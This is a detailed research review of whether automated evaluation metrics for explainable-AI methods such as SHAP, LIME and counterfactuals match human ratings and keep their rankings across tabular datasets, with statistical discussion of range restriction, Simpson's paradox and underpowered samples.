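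Dividing the observed correlation by √reliability would undo the shrinkage in principle, but the corrected value is unstable. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations* reports a simulation in which the true correlation was 0.80 and the corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, even though a correlation can't exceed 1.

Noisy human labels also complicate comparisons between metrics and people. *Beyond correlation* (2024) found that when labels are noisy, automatic judges can seem to agree with people as well as people agree with each other. Where people agreed closely, the automatic judges did clearly worse than people.

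### A narrow range of scores has a similar effect

A metric can't predict much if all the explanations have nearly the same score. Suppose ratings have a variance of 1, of which the metric explains 0.25 and other influences explain 0.75, so the correlation is √0.25 = 0.5. Suppose also that the relationship is the same on a second dataset, but the metric's standard deviation is half as large. The variance the metric explains falls to a quarter, 0.0625, while the other influences still contribute 0.75. The metric's share is now 0.0625 ÷ 0.8125 = 0.077, and the correlation is √0.077 = 0.28.

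The same problem occurs in university admissions. An entrance exam predicts grades less well among admitted students than it would among all applicants, because the admitted students all had high scores. *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* (Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard formula for estimating the correlation between exam scores and grades among all applicants. The formula assumes a straight-line relationship with even scatter around the line.

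Metrics for text show the same effect. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024) reports that ROUGE-1, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary, has a near-zero correlation with human judgments when the systems being ranked have very similar scores.

The range of scores on each dataset depends partly on the method that generates the counterfactuals. For Heart Disease, the method succeeded for only 25 of 60 test patients, and Liedeker and colleagues used all 25, whereas for Mushroom they could choose 30 from 755. If the Heart Disease counterfactuals happened to be alike, their scores would vary little, and the correlations would be weak even if people cared about the same properties on both datasets.

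Like noise, a narrow range cannot reverse the sign of a correlation by itself, but it makes a chance reversal more likely because it moves the correlation closer to zero. With 30 explanations, a true correlation of 0.5 would come out negative in about 2 of 1,000 samples, and one of 0.28 in about 70 of 1,000. But a true correlation of 0.28 would come out at −0.38 or lower in only about 1 of 5,600 samples.

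### One preference can produce opposite correlations

If people dislike explanations that are too short or too long, ratings rise to a peak and then fall as explanations get longer. The numbers below are invented, and higher ratings are better.

| Features changed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 2.0 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 2.0 |

The correlation between the number of features the method changes and the rating is +0.96 on a dataset where it changes one to four features, −0.96 on one where it changes four to seven, and zero across the whole range. People like four changes best on both datasets, but a researcher might conclude from the correlations that they want long explanations on the first and short ones on the second.

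Some evidence supports such a peak. Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, analysed 196 people's ratings of 30 counterfactual scenarios. The complexity scale ran from −2 (too simple) through 0 (as desired) to +2 (too complex). High satisfaction was most common near 0, and low satisfaction was more frequent at both ends.

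Domnich and colleagues describe complexity as independent of the other qualities people rated. In their factor analysis, its loading was just 0.03 on the main factor, which captured feasibility, trust and consistency. Factor analysis works from correlations, so it could miss a relationship that rises and then falls. However, the scale makes a peak likely, since people are unlikely to be satisfied with something they have called too simple or too complex. The result doesn't show that any particular number of changes is best.

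Two broader reviews report similar findings. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, concludes that a moderate level of detail could help people understand a model. *Towards a Comprehensive Human-Centred Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI* (2023) cites a finding that both too little and too much information reduce curiosity.

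The opposite signs on Mushroom and Obesity Levels could come from a single curved relationship between the ratings and a metric, if the two sets of explanations lay on different sides of the curve's peak. A simple check would be to plot the ratings against each metric, with a different colour for each dataset. If one curve fitted both sets of points, the dataset would matter only because it affected which explanations the method produced.

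### Combining groups can also reverse a correlation

A correlation across several groups reflects both the relationship within each group and the differences between the groups' averages. In *Simpson's paradox in psychological science*, Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013) give the example of a medicine for which higher doses go with worse recovery among men and among women, but with better recovery when the two groups are combined.

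The same could happen within a single dataset. Suppose six explanations from an obesity model fall into two groups according to the class the model predicted.

| | Features changed | Ratings | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People predicted to have normal weight | 1, 2, 3 | 2.2, 2.0, 1.8 | −1 |
| People predicted to have obesity | 4, 5, 6 | 3.2, 3.0, 2.8 | −1 |
| All six explanations | 1 to 6 | 1.8 to 3.2 | +0.69 |

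People in this example prefer fewer changes within each group. The combined correlation is positive because the second group has both more changes and higher ratings. Its ratings may be higher because its predictions were easier to believe. Obesity Levels has seven classes and the study used 30 explanations from it, so a similar effect could have produced or strengthened its positive correlations.

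In *Comprehensive analysis of correlation coefficients estimated from pooling heterogeneous microarray data*, Almeida-de-Macedo, Ransom and colleagues (2013) simulated the problem for measurements of gene activity. When the true correlation within every group was zero, differences between the group averages alone produced combined correlations from −0.56 to 0.48. They recommend calculating the correlation within each group and then combining the results.

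The trust score's correlation of 0.307 with quality comes from all 85 explanations together, so it needs the same scrutiny. The published average quality scores were close, at 2.06 on Mushroom, 2.09 on Obesity Levels and 2.19 on Heart Disease. Differences between datasets therefore account for only about 6 per cent of the variation in quality scores. Even if the trust score depended only on the dataset, its correlation with quality could be at most √0.06, or about 0.24, which is below the reported 0.307.

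If the 0.307 is a Pearson correlation, differences between the three datasets therefore can't produce all of it, so there must be a positive relationship within at least one dataset. That relationship could be quite weak. If differences between datasets contributed 0.17, the remaining 0.14 would be too small to distinguish from zero with 85 explanations.

### Why the Heart Disease result says little

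None of the metrics correlated significantly with ratings on the Heart Disease dataset, but a relationship may still exist. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, examined 599 articles and estimated that 76 to 85 per cent of psychology articles that discuss a nonsignificant finding wrongly take it to mean that there is no effect.

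With 25 explanations, an observed correlation of zero has a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.40 to +0.40. That range includes the weaker of the significant correlations on the other two datasets. A true correlation of 0.5, which Liedeker and colleagues count as large, would fail to reach significance about a quarter of the time.

Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, recommends an equivalence test for showing that a relationship is too small to matter. The researcher chooses the smallest correlation that would matter, in either direction. Liedeker and colleagues suggest that correlations below 0.30 have limited practical use, so 0.30 is a reasonable choice. The test is passed if the 90 per cent confidence interval lies entirely between −0.30 and +0.30. With the 25 explanations in the Heart Disease sample, even an observed correlation of zero would give an interval from −0.34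 to +0.34, so the sample was too small to pass whatever the ratings were.

A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, so it can support the hypothesis of no correlation. Wagenmakers, Verhagen and Ly (2015) provide Bayes factor tests for correlations in *How to quantify the evidence for the absence of a correlation*. If every correlation from −1 to +1 is equally plausible under the alternative hypothesis, an observed correlation of zero across 25 explanations gives a Bayes factor of about 4 in favour of no correlation. Halsey cites a guideline under which 3 is moderate evidence and 10 is strong. Any observed correlation other than zero would give less support.

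### What the three datasets can establish

The study gives good evidence that the correlation between a metric and people's ratings on one dataset can be a poor guide to another, since the correlations varied more than chance would normally allow. The reversal in diversity's correlation is hard to dismiss as an accident, but a new study should test it as a comparison chosen in advance. The evidence that people have different preferences for different datasets is weaker, because opposite signs could also come from a single shared preference that peaks at an intermediate value, or from a mixture of classes within Obesity Levels. The 25 explanations for Heart Disease don't establish whether the metrics work on that dataset.

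## What do other studies with people show about the effect of the dataset?

Other studies with people also found that automated metrics poorly predict what people find clear, and some found that the benefit of an explanation depends on the task. There is much less evidence on whether the match between a metric and human ratings changes with the dataset, as it did in Liedeker and colleagues' study. One study with five datasets collected data that could help answer this, but its published results are averages across all five.

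### Eight versions of SHAP on five datasets

In April 2026, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared eight versions of SHAP that differ in the values they substitute for a missing feature. Four of their datasets are public and cover pregnancy risk, German loans, income and home-equity credit. The fifth is private and contains card payments, some of them fraudulent. The datasets have between 6 and 54 features.

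The 37 participants completed 3,735 case reviews. Five were professional fraud analysts, and many of the others knew a lot about machine learning and Shapley values, so the group was not typical of the staff who review loans or patients. For each case, participants saw the model's risk score, the data and usually an explanation from one of the eight versions. The explanation was a bar chart of the four features with the largest contributions, plus short sentences such as "Age value of 70 is high". The layout never changed, and participants did not know which version they saw.

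The researchers also calculated automated metrics for each version:

- **Sparsity** is higher when a few features have most of the total contribution.
- **Sensitivity** is how much the explanation changes, relative to the model's output, when the case changes slightly.
- **Contrastivity** is how much the explanation differs between a case and an altered case with a different prediction.
- **Deletion** tests how quickly the model becomes uncertain as the most important features are removed.
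- **Insertion** tests how quickly the model becomes confident again as those features are put back.

The first three columns of the table give average ranks, where 1 is best and 8 is worst. The last column compares the odds of a "clear" rating with the average for all explanations.

| Version of SHAP | Sparsity | Sensitivity | Contrastivity | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Odds ratio for "clear" |
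|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint-marginal | 4.98 | 3.51 | 5.38 | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.52 |
| Counterfactual | 5.17 | 5.21 | 5.94 | 0.20 | 0.77 | 1.25 |
| Conditional | 5.68 | 4.73 | 3.92 | 0.16 | 0.77 | 1.23 |
| Marginal | 4.40 | 3.66 | 4.14 | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.18 |
| Mean baseline | 4.39 | 5.21 | 4.65 | 0.19 | 0.83 | 1.17 |
| Uniform | 5.25 | 2.81 | 6.09 | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Filtered conditional | 2.15 | 6.77 | 1.47 | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
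| Zero baseline | 3.97 | 4.10 | 4.40 | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.57 |

The filtered conditional version had the best scores for sparsity, contrastivity and insertion, but people were less likely than average to call it clear. The joint-marginal version was the clearest, although it tied for the lowest insertion score. If people called 60 per cent of all explanations clear, an odds ratio of 0.68 would correspond to about 50 per cent, and 1.52 to about 70 per cent.

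Across the eight versions, clarity has a rank correlation of −0.67 with insertion and −0.60 with sparsity. Neither is statistically significant, because with only eight versions a correlation has to be beyond about ±0.74. The results therefore aren't enough to conclude that people dislike explanations with good scores, but they also give a designer no reason to expect the version with the best insertion score to be the clearest.

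The loan example suggests one reason the zero baseline did so badly. Measured from zero, the applicant's six-year credit history adds 9 points, even though the average applicant has ten years. An analyst who can see that six years is short would probably be confused by a chart that counts it in the applicant's favour.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also used the metrics to predict the ratings of individual cases. No metric was positively associated with clarity or confidence, and confidence was lower for sparser explanations. However, the chart always showed four features, so a sparser explanation only had a larger difference between the longest bars and the rest. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether people prefer explanations with fewer features.

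### More confidence, but no clear gain in accuracy

No version reliably improved participants' accuracy. Compared with no explanation, the odds ratios for a correct decision ranged from 0.76 to 1.19. Three versions raised confidence much more clearly, with odds ratios of 1.58 for the conditional version, 1.55 for the counterfactual and 1.49 for the mean baseline. The uniform version had almost no effect on confidence, with an odds ratio of 1.02.

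The researchers warn that explanations may encourage automation bias, a tendency to rely too much on a system. The rise in confidence is consistent with that, but a direct test would check whether explanations made people more likely to follow the model when it was wrong.

The accuracy results also don't rule out a useful benefit. The standard error for the joint-marginal version implies a 95 per cent confidence interval for the odds ratio from about 0.8 to 1.7. If people were right 75 per cent of the time without an explanation, they would be right between 71 and 84 per cent of the time with one.

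### What an average across datasets can hide

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues analysed all five datasets together. In simplified form, their model of clarity is

log odds of "clear" = effect of the version + effect of the dataset + effects of the case and the participant

The dataset term allows for people finding all explanations clearer on one dataset than on another. But the model applies a single effect for each version to every dataset. If a version doubled the odds of a "clear" rating on the loan data and halved them on the fraud data, and people reviewed equal numbers of cases from each, the estimated odds ratio would be close to 1.

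The analysis of the metrics has the same limitation. It shows a general mismatch between metrics and ratings, but not whether the mismatch is larger on some datasets. Testing this would require an interaction term, which lets the effect of a metric differ between datasets.

Other researchers could run that analysis, because Feedzai, the fraud-detection company where several of the original researchers work, has released all 3,735 responses in the repository *SHAP Value Function Evaluation*. The repository has separate scripts for accuracy, confidence, clarity and response time, but its description lists no analysis by dataset, and nobody appears to have published one since.

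The responses could reveal only large differences. Spread evenly over five datasets and nine conditions (eight versions and no explanation), they would give 83 reviews per combination. If about 60 per cent of ratings were "clear", the margin of error would be about 15 percentage points for the gap between two versions on one dataset, and about 21 points for the change in that gap from one dataset to another. The 20-point gap between the joint-marginal and filtered conditional versions would therefore have to disappear or reverse on another dataset before the data could show a difference between the two datasets. These figures ignore that the same people rated many cases.

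The metric scores varied widely. The zero baseline's average rank for sparsity was 3.97, with a standard deviation of 2.74. Ranks drawn at random from 1 to 8 would have a standard deviation of 2.29, so this version probably did very well in some settings and very badly in others. The spread combines differences between datasets, models and samples, so we can't tell from it how much was due to the dataset.

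### The same explanations on two decision tasks

Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, compared two tasks. In one, participants predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In the other, they predicted whether spruce or fir was the main type of tree in an area of forest. In a pilot study, 83 per cent of people said they knew more about the first task.

In the main experiments, 782 participants predicted reoffending and 561 predicted forest cover. For each of 32 decisions, participants gave their own prediction, saw the model's prediction, and then gave a final answer. One group saw no explanations. The other four groups each saw one type: the importance of each feature, each feature's contribution to the prediction, similar cases, or counterfactuals.

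Wang and Yin tested whether each type of explanation helped people understand the model, recognise when it was uncertain, and trust it when it was right but not when it was wrong. When the task was predicting reoffending, feature contributions met more of these goals than the other types, while counterfactuals did not seem to help people judge when to trust the model. When the task was predicting forest cover, many of the explanations met none of the goals. A team that chose feature contributions based on the reoffending results could not have counted on the same benefits for forest cover.

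Counting the goals that an explanation meets can exaggerate the difference between tasks, because an explanation may narrowly pass a test on one task and narrowly fail it on the other. But the pattern found with a simple model also held with a complex one in *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, an extended study with three experiments. Feature contributions again met more of the goals on the familiar task.

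Changing the dataset does not always change the result. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2021) found no conclusive evidence that explanations improved decisions beyond the model's prediction alone. Its two tasks were predicting income and reoffending, according to *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), which compares many such experiments.

People's opinions can also vary between datasets even when their performance doesn't. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021) compared fixed explanations with interactive ones. On two datasets about reoffending, participants were more likely to find the AI's help useful when the explanations were interactive, but this was not the case on a dataset of written biographies. Interactive explanations did not significantly improve performance on any of the three.

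### Two fraud experiments with different conclusions

Two experiments at the same online retailer, with the same analysts and explanation methods, show how much the results can depend on the sample of cases. In the first, *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Belém and colleagues, 2021), three professional analysts reviewed purchases that the retailer's fraud model was unsure about. They saw the data alone, then the data with the model's score, and then both with an explanation from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, a feature attribution method for decision trees.

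The researchers chose the sample so that half the purchases were fraudulent, which means an analyst who approved every purchase would be right half the time. Accuracy was 62 per cent with the data alone, 51 per cent with the score, and between 57 and 60 per cent with explanations. Explanations therefore seemed to recover much of the accuracy lost with the score, although the improvement over the score alone was not statistically significant.

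In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with the same analysts and purchases they had not seen before. The researchers used the actual fraud rate for such purchases, 15 per cent, and included 500 purchases in each condition instead of 200 or 300. Analysts could also pass a purchase to a senior colleague, as they can in their normal work. This time the score improved accuracy, and adding explanations did not improve it significantly further.

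Part of the contrast arises because accuracy is an average of the success rates on fraudulent and legitimate purchases, weighted by how many of each are in the sample. The middle column of the table applies the success rates from the first experiment to a sample with 15 per cent fraud.

| What analysts saw | First experiment, 50% fraud | First experiment, recalculated for 15% fraud | Second experiment, 15% fraud |
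|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 77.0% | 76.6% |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 72.1% | 82.2% |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 80.5% | 83.2% |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 78.1% | 80.9% |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 79.5% | 81.9% |

Recalculating the results from the same decisions moves all three explanation methods from below "data only" to above it. It also brings four of the five results within about three percentage points of those in the second experiment. The fifth, for the score without an explanation, is ten points lower. That result came from only 200 purchases, so chance may account for some of the gap. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the gap may also arise because analysts who expect little fraud do worse when half the cases are fraudulent, but neither experiment tested this.

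Accuracy is also a poor measure of success, because approving every purchase in the second experiment would have been 85 per cent accurate, better than the analysts in any condition. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore measured the share of possible revenue lost to wrong decisions. For a 100-dollar purchase, their formula counts a missed fraud as a loss of 300 dollars and a blocked legitimate purchase as a loss of 80 dollars. LIME had the highest accuracy but also the largest loss, at 11.6 per cent, compared with 8.9 per cent for the score alone. The difference in losses was not significant, but it illustrates that two reasonable measures can rank the same methods in opposite orders.

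Both experiments had only three analysts. They saw the conditions in a fixed order, so practice or fatigue could have affected the comparisons between methods.

### Higher ratings without better decisions

The analysts in the second fraud experiment said they were sure of 36 per cent of their decisions with LIME, up from 24 per cent with the score alone. They also rated the available information as high quality 68 per cent of the time with LIME, up from 54 per cent. But their decisions were no better, and they took longer on average with every explanation method.

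Two extra conditions make the gap clearer. In one, the explanation listed random features, and in the other it listed irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the purchase time. The analysts noticed that something was wrong and rated these explanations much lower, but their losses were similar to those with real explanations.

Buçinca and colleagues had already found a similar gap between ratings and decisions in their meal experiments. A metric could therefore match ratings on every dataset and still fail to identify the explanations that help people decide. Higher ratings on one dataset also don't necessarily mean that the explanations are more useful there.

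### Why people may judge explanations differently on different datasets

Researchers have suggested several reasons why results differ between datasets and tested some of them. The tests mostly measured how well people performed or how they rated explanations. None of the experiments in the table tested whether any of these factors changes the correlation between a metric and human ratings.

| Possible reason | Evidence |
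|---|---|
| Familiarity with the subject | Partly tested: results differed between a familiar and an unfamiliar task, but the tasks also differed in other ways |
| Type of feature | Tested for how well people predict the model's decisions, but not for ratings |
| Unexpected predictions | Tested for ratings |
| Uncertain predictions | Tested for ratings |
| How well people do without help | Tested for decisions on two text tasks |
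| Number of classes | Conjecture |
| Stakes | Conjecture |

Wang and Yin's tasks differed most obviously in familiarity, but also in their features, models and consequences. *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022) suggests how familiarity could affect which explanations work best. Participants in its experiment ran an imaginary zoo and had to work out which plants kept its aliens healthy. After every two feeding rounds, they saw counterfactuals showing what would have worked better. One group saw the closest counterfactuals, which changed their own choices the least, while the other saw "plausible" ones, which had to match a case in the training data.

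Among the 74 participants in the final analysis, those who saw the closest counterfactuals did better in the last two of the 12 rounds than those who saw the plausible ones, although Kuhl and colleagues had expected the plausible ones to help more. The two groups rated their explanations almost equally helpful, at 3.70 and 3.64 out of 5. The researchers suggest that plausibility didn't help because nobody knew what was normal in the alien world.

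If they are right, a metric that rewards realistic cases, such as the trust score, might match people's judgments better when the subject is familiar. But Kuhl and colleagues did not include a familiar task for comparison, so this remains a conjecture.

**The type of feature** affected people's accuracy in an experiment reported in *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022). The 127 participants predicted whether an app would judge a person to be over the legal alcohol limit for driving. They practised on 40 cases with feedback and then judged 40 more without it. They were more accurate when the question was about a categorical feature, such as whether the person had a full stomach, than a numerical one, such as body weight. They also improved with practice on the categorical features but not on the numerical ones.

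The difference may come from the number of possible values rather than the type of feature. The categorical features had two values each, while weight had 36 in the study's cases and drinking time had 60. Accuracy tended to be lower for features with more values. This could matter for the Mushroom dataset, whose features are all categorical. However, Warren and colleagues collected satisfaction ratings only once, at the end, so their experiment can't show whether people rate explanations with categorical features more highly.

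The study does give another reason not to treat ratings and understanding as the same thing. People who saw counterfactuals were more satisfied and trusted the app more than people who saw simple causal explanations, such as "John is over the limit because he drank 5 units", but the two groups were about equally accurate.

**Unexpected predictions** may make people want more from an explanation. *Influence of Context on Users' Views about Explanations for Decision-Tree Predictions* (Maruf, Zukerman and colleagues, 2023) used a dataset of childcare applications and one of telephone customers. In one example, a child who already has good childcare would normally be likely to go on a waiting list, but the model predicts a priority place. A basic explanation lists the features that led to the prediction. A longer version also acknowledges what people might have expected and explains why this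 case is different. Participants found the longer version especially valuable when they had not expected the prediction.

The correlation between ratings and the number of features in an explanation could therefore be positive on a dataset with many surprising predictions and negative on one with few, although Maruf and colleagues did not test this.

**The more uncertain the model was**, the less likely people in Oliveira e Silva and colleagues' study were to call an explanation clear or to feel confident in their decision. If a model is uncertain about most heart patients but few mushrooms, the average rating could be lower for heart disease even if the explanations are equally good. The model's uncertainty would affect the correlation between a metric and the ratings only if the metric was also related to that uncertainty.

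One bad impression can affect several ratings at once. *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) describes the survey that produced Domnich and colleagues' ratings. Nearly all the rated qualities were correlated, probably because people judged each explanation as a whole. An unconvincing prediction could therefore lower the ratings for both trust and completeness, even though completeness doesn't depend on whether the prediction is right.

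**How well people do without help** limits what an explanation can add. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed experiments on detecting deceptive text and on judging whether a text was positive or negative. Explanations could add substantially more in one task than in the other. The study recommends first testing people without explanations, then choosing explanations that supply what they are missing. The same approach should work for tabular data, but these experiments did not test it.

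Liedeker and colleagues conjecture that **the number of classes** may have mattered in their obesity dataset. With two classes, a counterfactual has only one possible alternative, but with seven, people may wonder why it leads to one class and not another, and they may want more detail. Researchers could test this by showing the same people the same obesity cases twice, once with seven classes and once with just "obese" and "not obese".

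**Stakes** are also untested as a separate cause. People may want a fuller explanation for a prison sentence than for the type of tree in a forest, but the effects of stakes and familiarity can't be separated in Wang and Yin's tasks. Domnich and colleagues recommend adapting explanations to the subject and to people's expertise, but they analysed all the scenarios together and did not compare subjects. In a simple experiment with the mushroom data, half the participants could be told that someone is about to eat the mushroom and the other half that it is for a museum catalogue. The data, the model and the explanations would be identical, so any systematic difference in the ratings would come from the stakes.

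## Does the order of explanation methods change from one tabular dataset to another?

The order changes between datasets for some pairs of methods, but for others researchers have found the same order on every real dataset they tried. It changes most easily when two methods have similar scores, especially on stability metrics. Several of the consistent orders are partly explained by the metric's resemblance to one of the methods. All the results below come from automated metrics, so a change in order does not mean that people's preferences changed.

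### Three methods on 32 datasets

In May 2026, Pereira and colleagues compared LIME, feature ablation and Kernel SHAP, a version of SHAP that estimates each feature's contribution from a sample of feature combinations. They trained a logistic regression, a random forest and an XGBoost model on each of 32 datasets. For each class, they chose up to five cases that all three models predicted correctly and up to five that all three got wrong.

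Their main faithfulness metric removes features and measures how well the contributions correlate with the resulting changes in the prediction. They flip the sign, so −1 is the best score and +1 the worst. They sort the results into ten bands by the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that balances false alarms against missed cases. They also separate correct predictions from wrong ones, which gives 20 groups, and the table shows the averages for five of them.

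| F1 score of the model | Predictions | LIME | Kernel SHAP | Feature ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–55% | Correct | −0.081 | −0.566 | −0.882 |
| 50–55% | Wrong | 0.096 | −0.529 | −0.807 |
| 75–80% | Correct | −0.284 | −0.344 | −0.944 |
| 95–100% | Correct | −0.254 | −0.276 | −0.909 |
| 95–100% | Wrong | −0.502 | −0.209 | −0.987 |

Feature ablation comes first in all 20 groups, but much of that lead arises because the metric removes features in nearly the same way as the method does. Pereira and colleagues point out this similarity. If the metric and the method both replace one feature at a time with its average, the metric measures exactly the changes that feature ablation reports, so the correlation is perfect on any dataset.

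Kernel SHAP beats LIME in 19 of the 20 groups. The exception is the last row of the table, where LIME beats Kernel SHAP for every model. LIME's worst score in that group was −0.424, while Kernel SHAP's best was −0.262. However, models this accurate make few mistakes, so the group probably contains few cases.

A second faithfulness metric, selectivity, removes features one by one, starting with the largest contribution, and tracks how quickly the prediction falls. Feature ablation still has the best average in 14 groups, though by tiny margins. LIME beats Kernel SHAP in 14 groups, loses in five and ties in one, so these two faithfulness metrics usually rank LIME and Kernel SHAP in opposite orders. But their selectivity scores never differ by more than 0.033, so the two methods are close to tied on this metric.

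The order is different again when methods are ranked by stability. When Pereira and colleagues altered the cases slightly, Kernel SHAP's explanations changed the most on average in all 20 groups. LIME was the most stable method in ten groups and feature ablation in the other ten. For correct predictions, LIME was more stable than feature ablation in the 90–95 per cent band (0.181 against 0.641, where lower is better), but less stable in the 95–100 per cent band (0.374 against 0.078). Each method was more stable in the same five bands for wrong predictions as for correct ones, so the split is more likely to come from the models and datasets in each band than from the choice of individual cases.

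LIME was the most stable method in every group when stability was measured by the largest change instead of the average change. Feature ablation was usually stable but occasionally changed by a large amount. It had one score of 72.6 in a group where LIME's worst score was 0.994.

### Why accuracy bands can hide a reversal

Comparing accuracy bands is different from comparing datasets, because the three models for one dataset can fall into three different bands, and each band mixes datasets with different subjects and numbers of features. A change in order between two bands could come from the datasets, the types of model or the accuracy itself.

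The averages can also hide a change of order within a band. For correct predictions in the 65–70 per cent band, Kernel SHAP has a much better average score (−0.439) than LIME (−0.184). But LIME's best score for any model was −0.979, while Kernel SHAP's was −0.931, so LIME must have beaten Kernel SHAP for at least one model. The published ranges don't show how many more such models there were; that would require a table with one row for each dataset and model.

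### Two studies in which SHAP and LIME kept their order

Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, report results for each dataset separately. Their models predict house prices from eight features (California Housing) and the quality of red wine from 11 chemical measurements (Wine Quality). Equally accurate models can rely on different features, which researchers call the Rashomon effect. They therefore trained 85 models on each dataset and kept every model whose error was within 15 per cent of the lowest, which left 16 for California Housing and 27 for Wine Quality.

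They then shifted one feature at a time by a fixed amount and compared the change in the prediction with the explanation.

| Test | Houses: SHAP | Houses: LIME | Wine: SHAP | Wine: LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between contributions and changes (higher is better) | 0.626 | 0.711 | 0.290 | 0.313 |
| Cases where the "most important" feature did not matter more than the "least important" (lower is better) | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
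| Share of "irrelevant" features that still had an effect (lower is better) | 0.334 | 0.303 | 0.281 | 0.260 |
| Cases where the top two contributions were out of proportion to their effects (lower is better) | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

LIME matches or beats SHAP in every row on both datasets. The scores change a great deal between datasets, with three tests giving worse results on wine and the test in the third row giving better ones. LIME's lead in rank correlation shrinks from 0.085 to 0.023 on wine. SHAP's scores for individual wine models ranged from 0.20 to 0.35, so the choice between two good models can matter more than the choice between the two methods.

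A test that moves every feature by the same amount also favours explanations that list slopes. In the loan model, adding one unit to a feature moves the score by 0.5 for income, 0.6 for debt, 1.5 for credit history and 5 for missed payments. A list of slopes has a rank correlation of 1 with those changes. SHAP correctly measures something else, which is how much each feature moves this applicant's score away from the average. It puts debt first because this applicant's debt is far above average, and its rank correlation with the changes is only 0.2. LIME's coefficients are usually closer to slopes, so part of its lead may come from the test's design, like feature ablation's lead in Pereira and colleagues' benchmark.

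SHAP consistently came first in another 2026 study, *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* by Conti, Parafita and Brando. LIME and SHAP both use random samples, so running them twice on the same case can give different contributions. Conti and colleagues ran each method 50 times on each of 50 cases per dataset. Starting from the top of the list of features, they counted how many had contributions that stayed clearly apart across the runs. Two features whose contributions overlap could easily swap places in the next run.

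SHAP had better results than LIME on all four datasets (Churn, Diabetes, Heart Disease and Mobile) with all four types of model. On Churn and Diabetes it did better on every case. The difference was smaller on Heart Disease, where with a random forest SHAP did better on 64 per cent of cases, LIME did better on 26 per cent and the rest were ties.

This is the opposite of Pereira and colleagues' finding that LIME was more stable than Kernel SHAP in all 20 groups. Pereira and colleagues measured stability when the case changed, whereas Conti and colleagues measured it when the calculation was repeated on the same case. The studies also used different settings, and both methods depend on settings such as the number of samples. A lender could therefore find consistent evidence across datasets in favor of either method, depending on which kind of stability it looked up.

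### Reversals between individual datasets

*AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) compared five methods on two real datasets, Adult Income and Credit Card Default. One of the methods, also named AGOP-IxG, is Katakam's own. It starts from the gradient, filters out directions in which the model's output rarely changes, and multiplies the result by the feature's distance from its average. InputXGradient is a simpler method that skips the filter and multiplies the gradient by the feature's distance from zero, as in the "measured from zero" column of the loan example.

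For each method, the test ranks the features by their average contribution over the training cases. It then replaces the top 5 to 50 per cent of features with their averages, retrains the model and measures its accuracy. A good ranking puts the most useful features first, so replacing them should cause the largest loss of accuracy. Katakam reports the area under the accuracy curve, and dividing that area by 0.5, the width of the curve, gives the average accuracy.

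| Method | Adult Income: average accuracy | Credit Card Default: average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before any removal | 81.5% | 77.4% |
| Integrated gradients | 78.8% | 76.3% |
| InputXGradient | 78.8% | 76.7% |
| LIME | 79.0% | 74.9% |
| SHAP | 79.5% | 75.1% |
| AGOP-IxG | 80.1% | 75.7% |

Lower values are better, so the two methods that lead on Adult Income come last on Credit Card Default. Some of these gaps are within the variation between Katakam's four repetitions, but the reversal between InputXGradient and AGOP-IxG is larger than that, with InputXGradient ahead of AGOP-IxG by about seven standard errors on Adult Income and behind it by about five on Credit Card Default.

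Katakam concludes that all five methods find comparably important features, because the areas are all close to 0.4 and differ by less than 0.01. That comparison understates the differences, because a ranking can only affect how much accuracy the model loses. On Credit Card Default, the average loss was 2.5 percentage points with LIME's ranking and 0.7 with InputXGradient's. The reversal is therefore worth taking seriously, although it concerns an average ranking of features and not the explanation that any one person would receive.

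Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) report a larger set of results, covering 16 datasets with ten cases from each. One of their metrics, fidelity error, measures how far an explanation's linear formula is from the model's predictions on altered copies of the case. They compared LIME with MAPLE, another method that fits a linear model around a case. LIME had the lower error on ten datasets and MAPLE on six.

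The split follows the number of features exactly. After the researchers converted every column into yes-or-no features, the ten datasets on which LIME did better had between 12 and 69 features, and the six on which MAPLE did better had between 149 and 1,652. On two of those six, Nomao and Speed Dating, the methods nearly tied. The comparison is also uneven, because the researchers limited LIME to five features but set no limit for MAPLE, which used an average of 598 on the largest dataset. MAPLE's lower error there may show only that a long explanation can fit a complicated model better than a short one.

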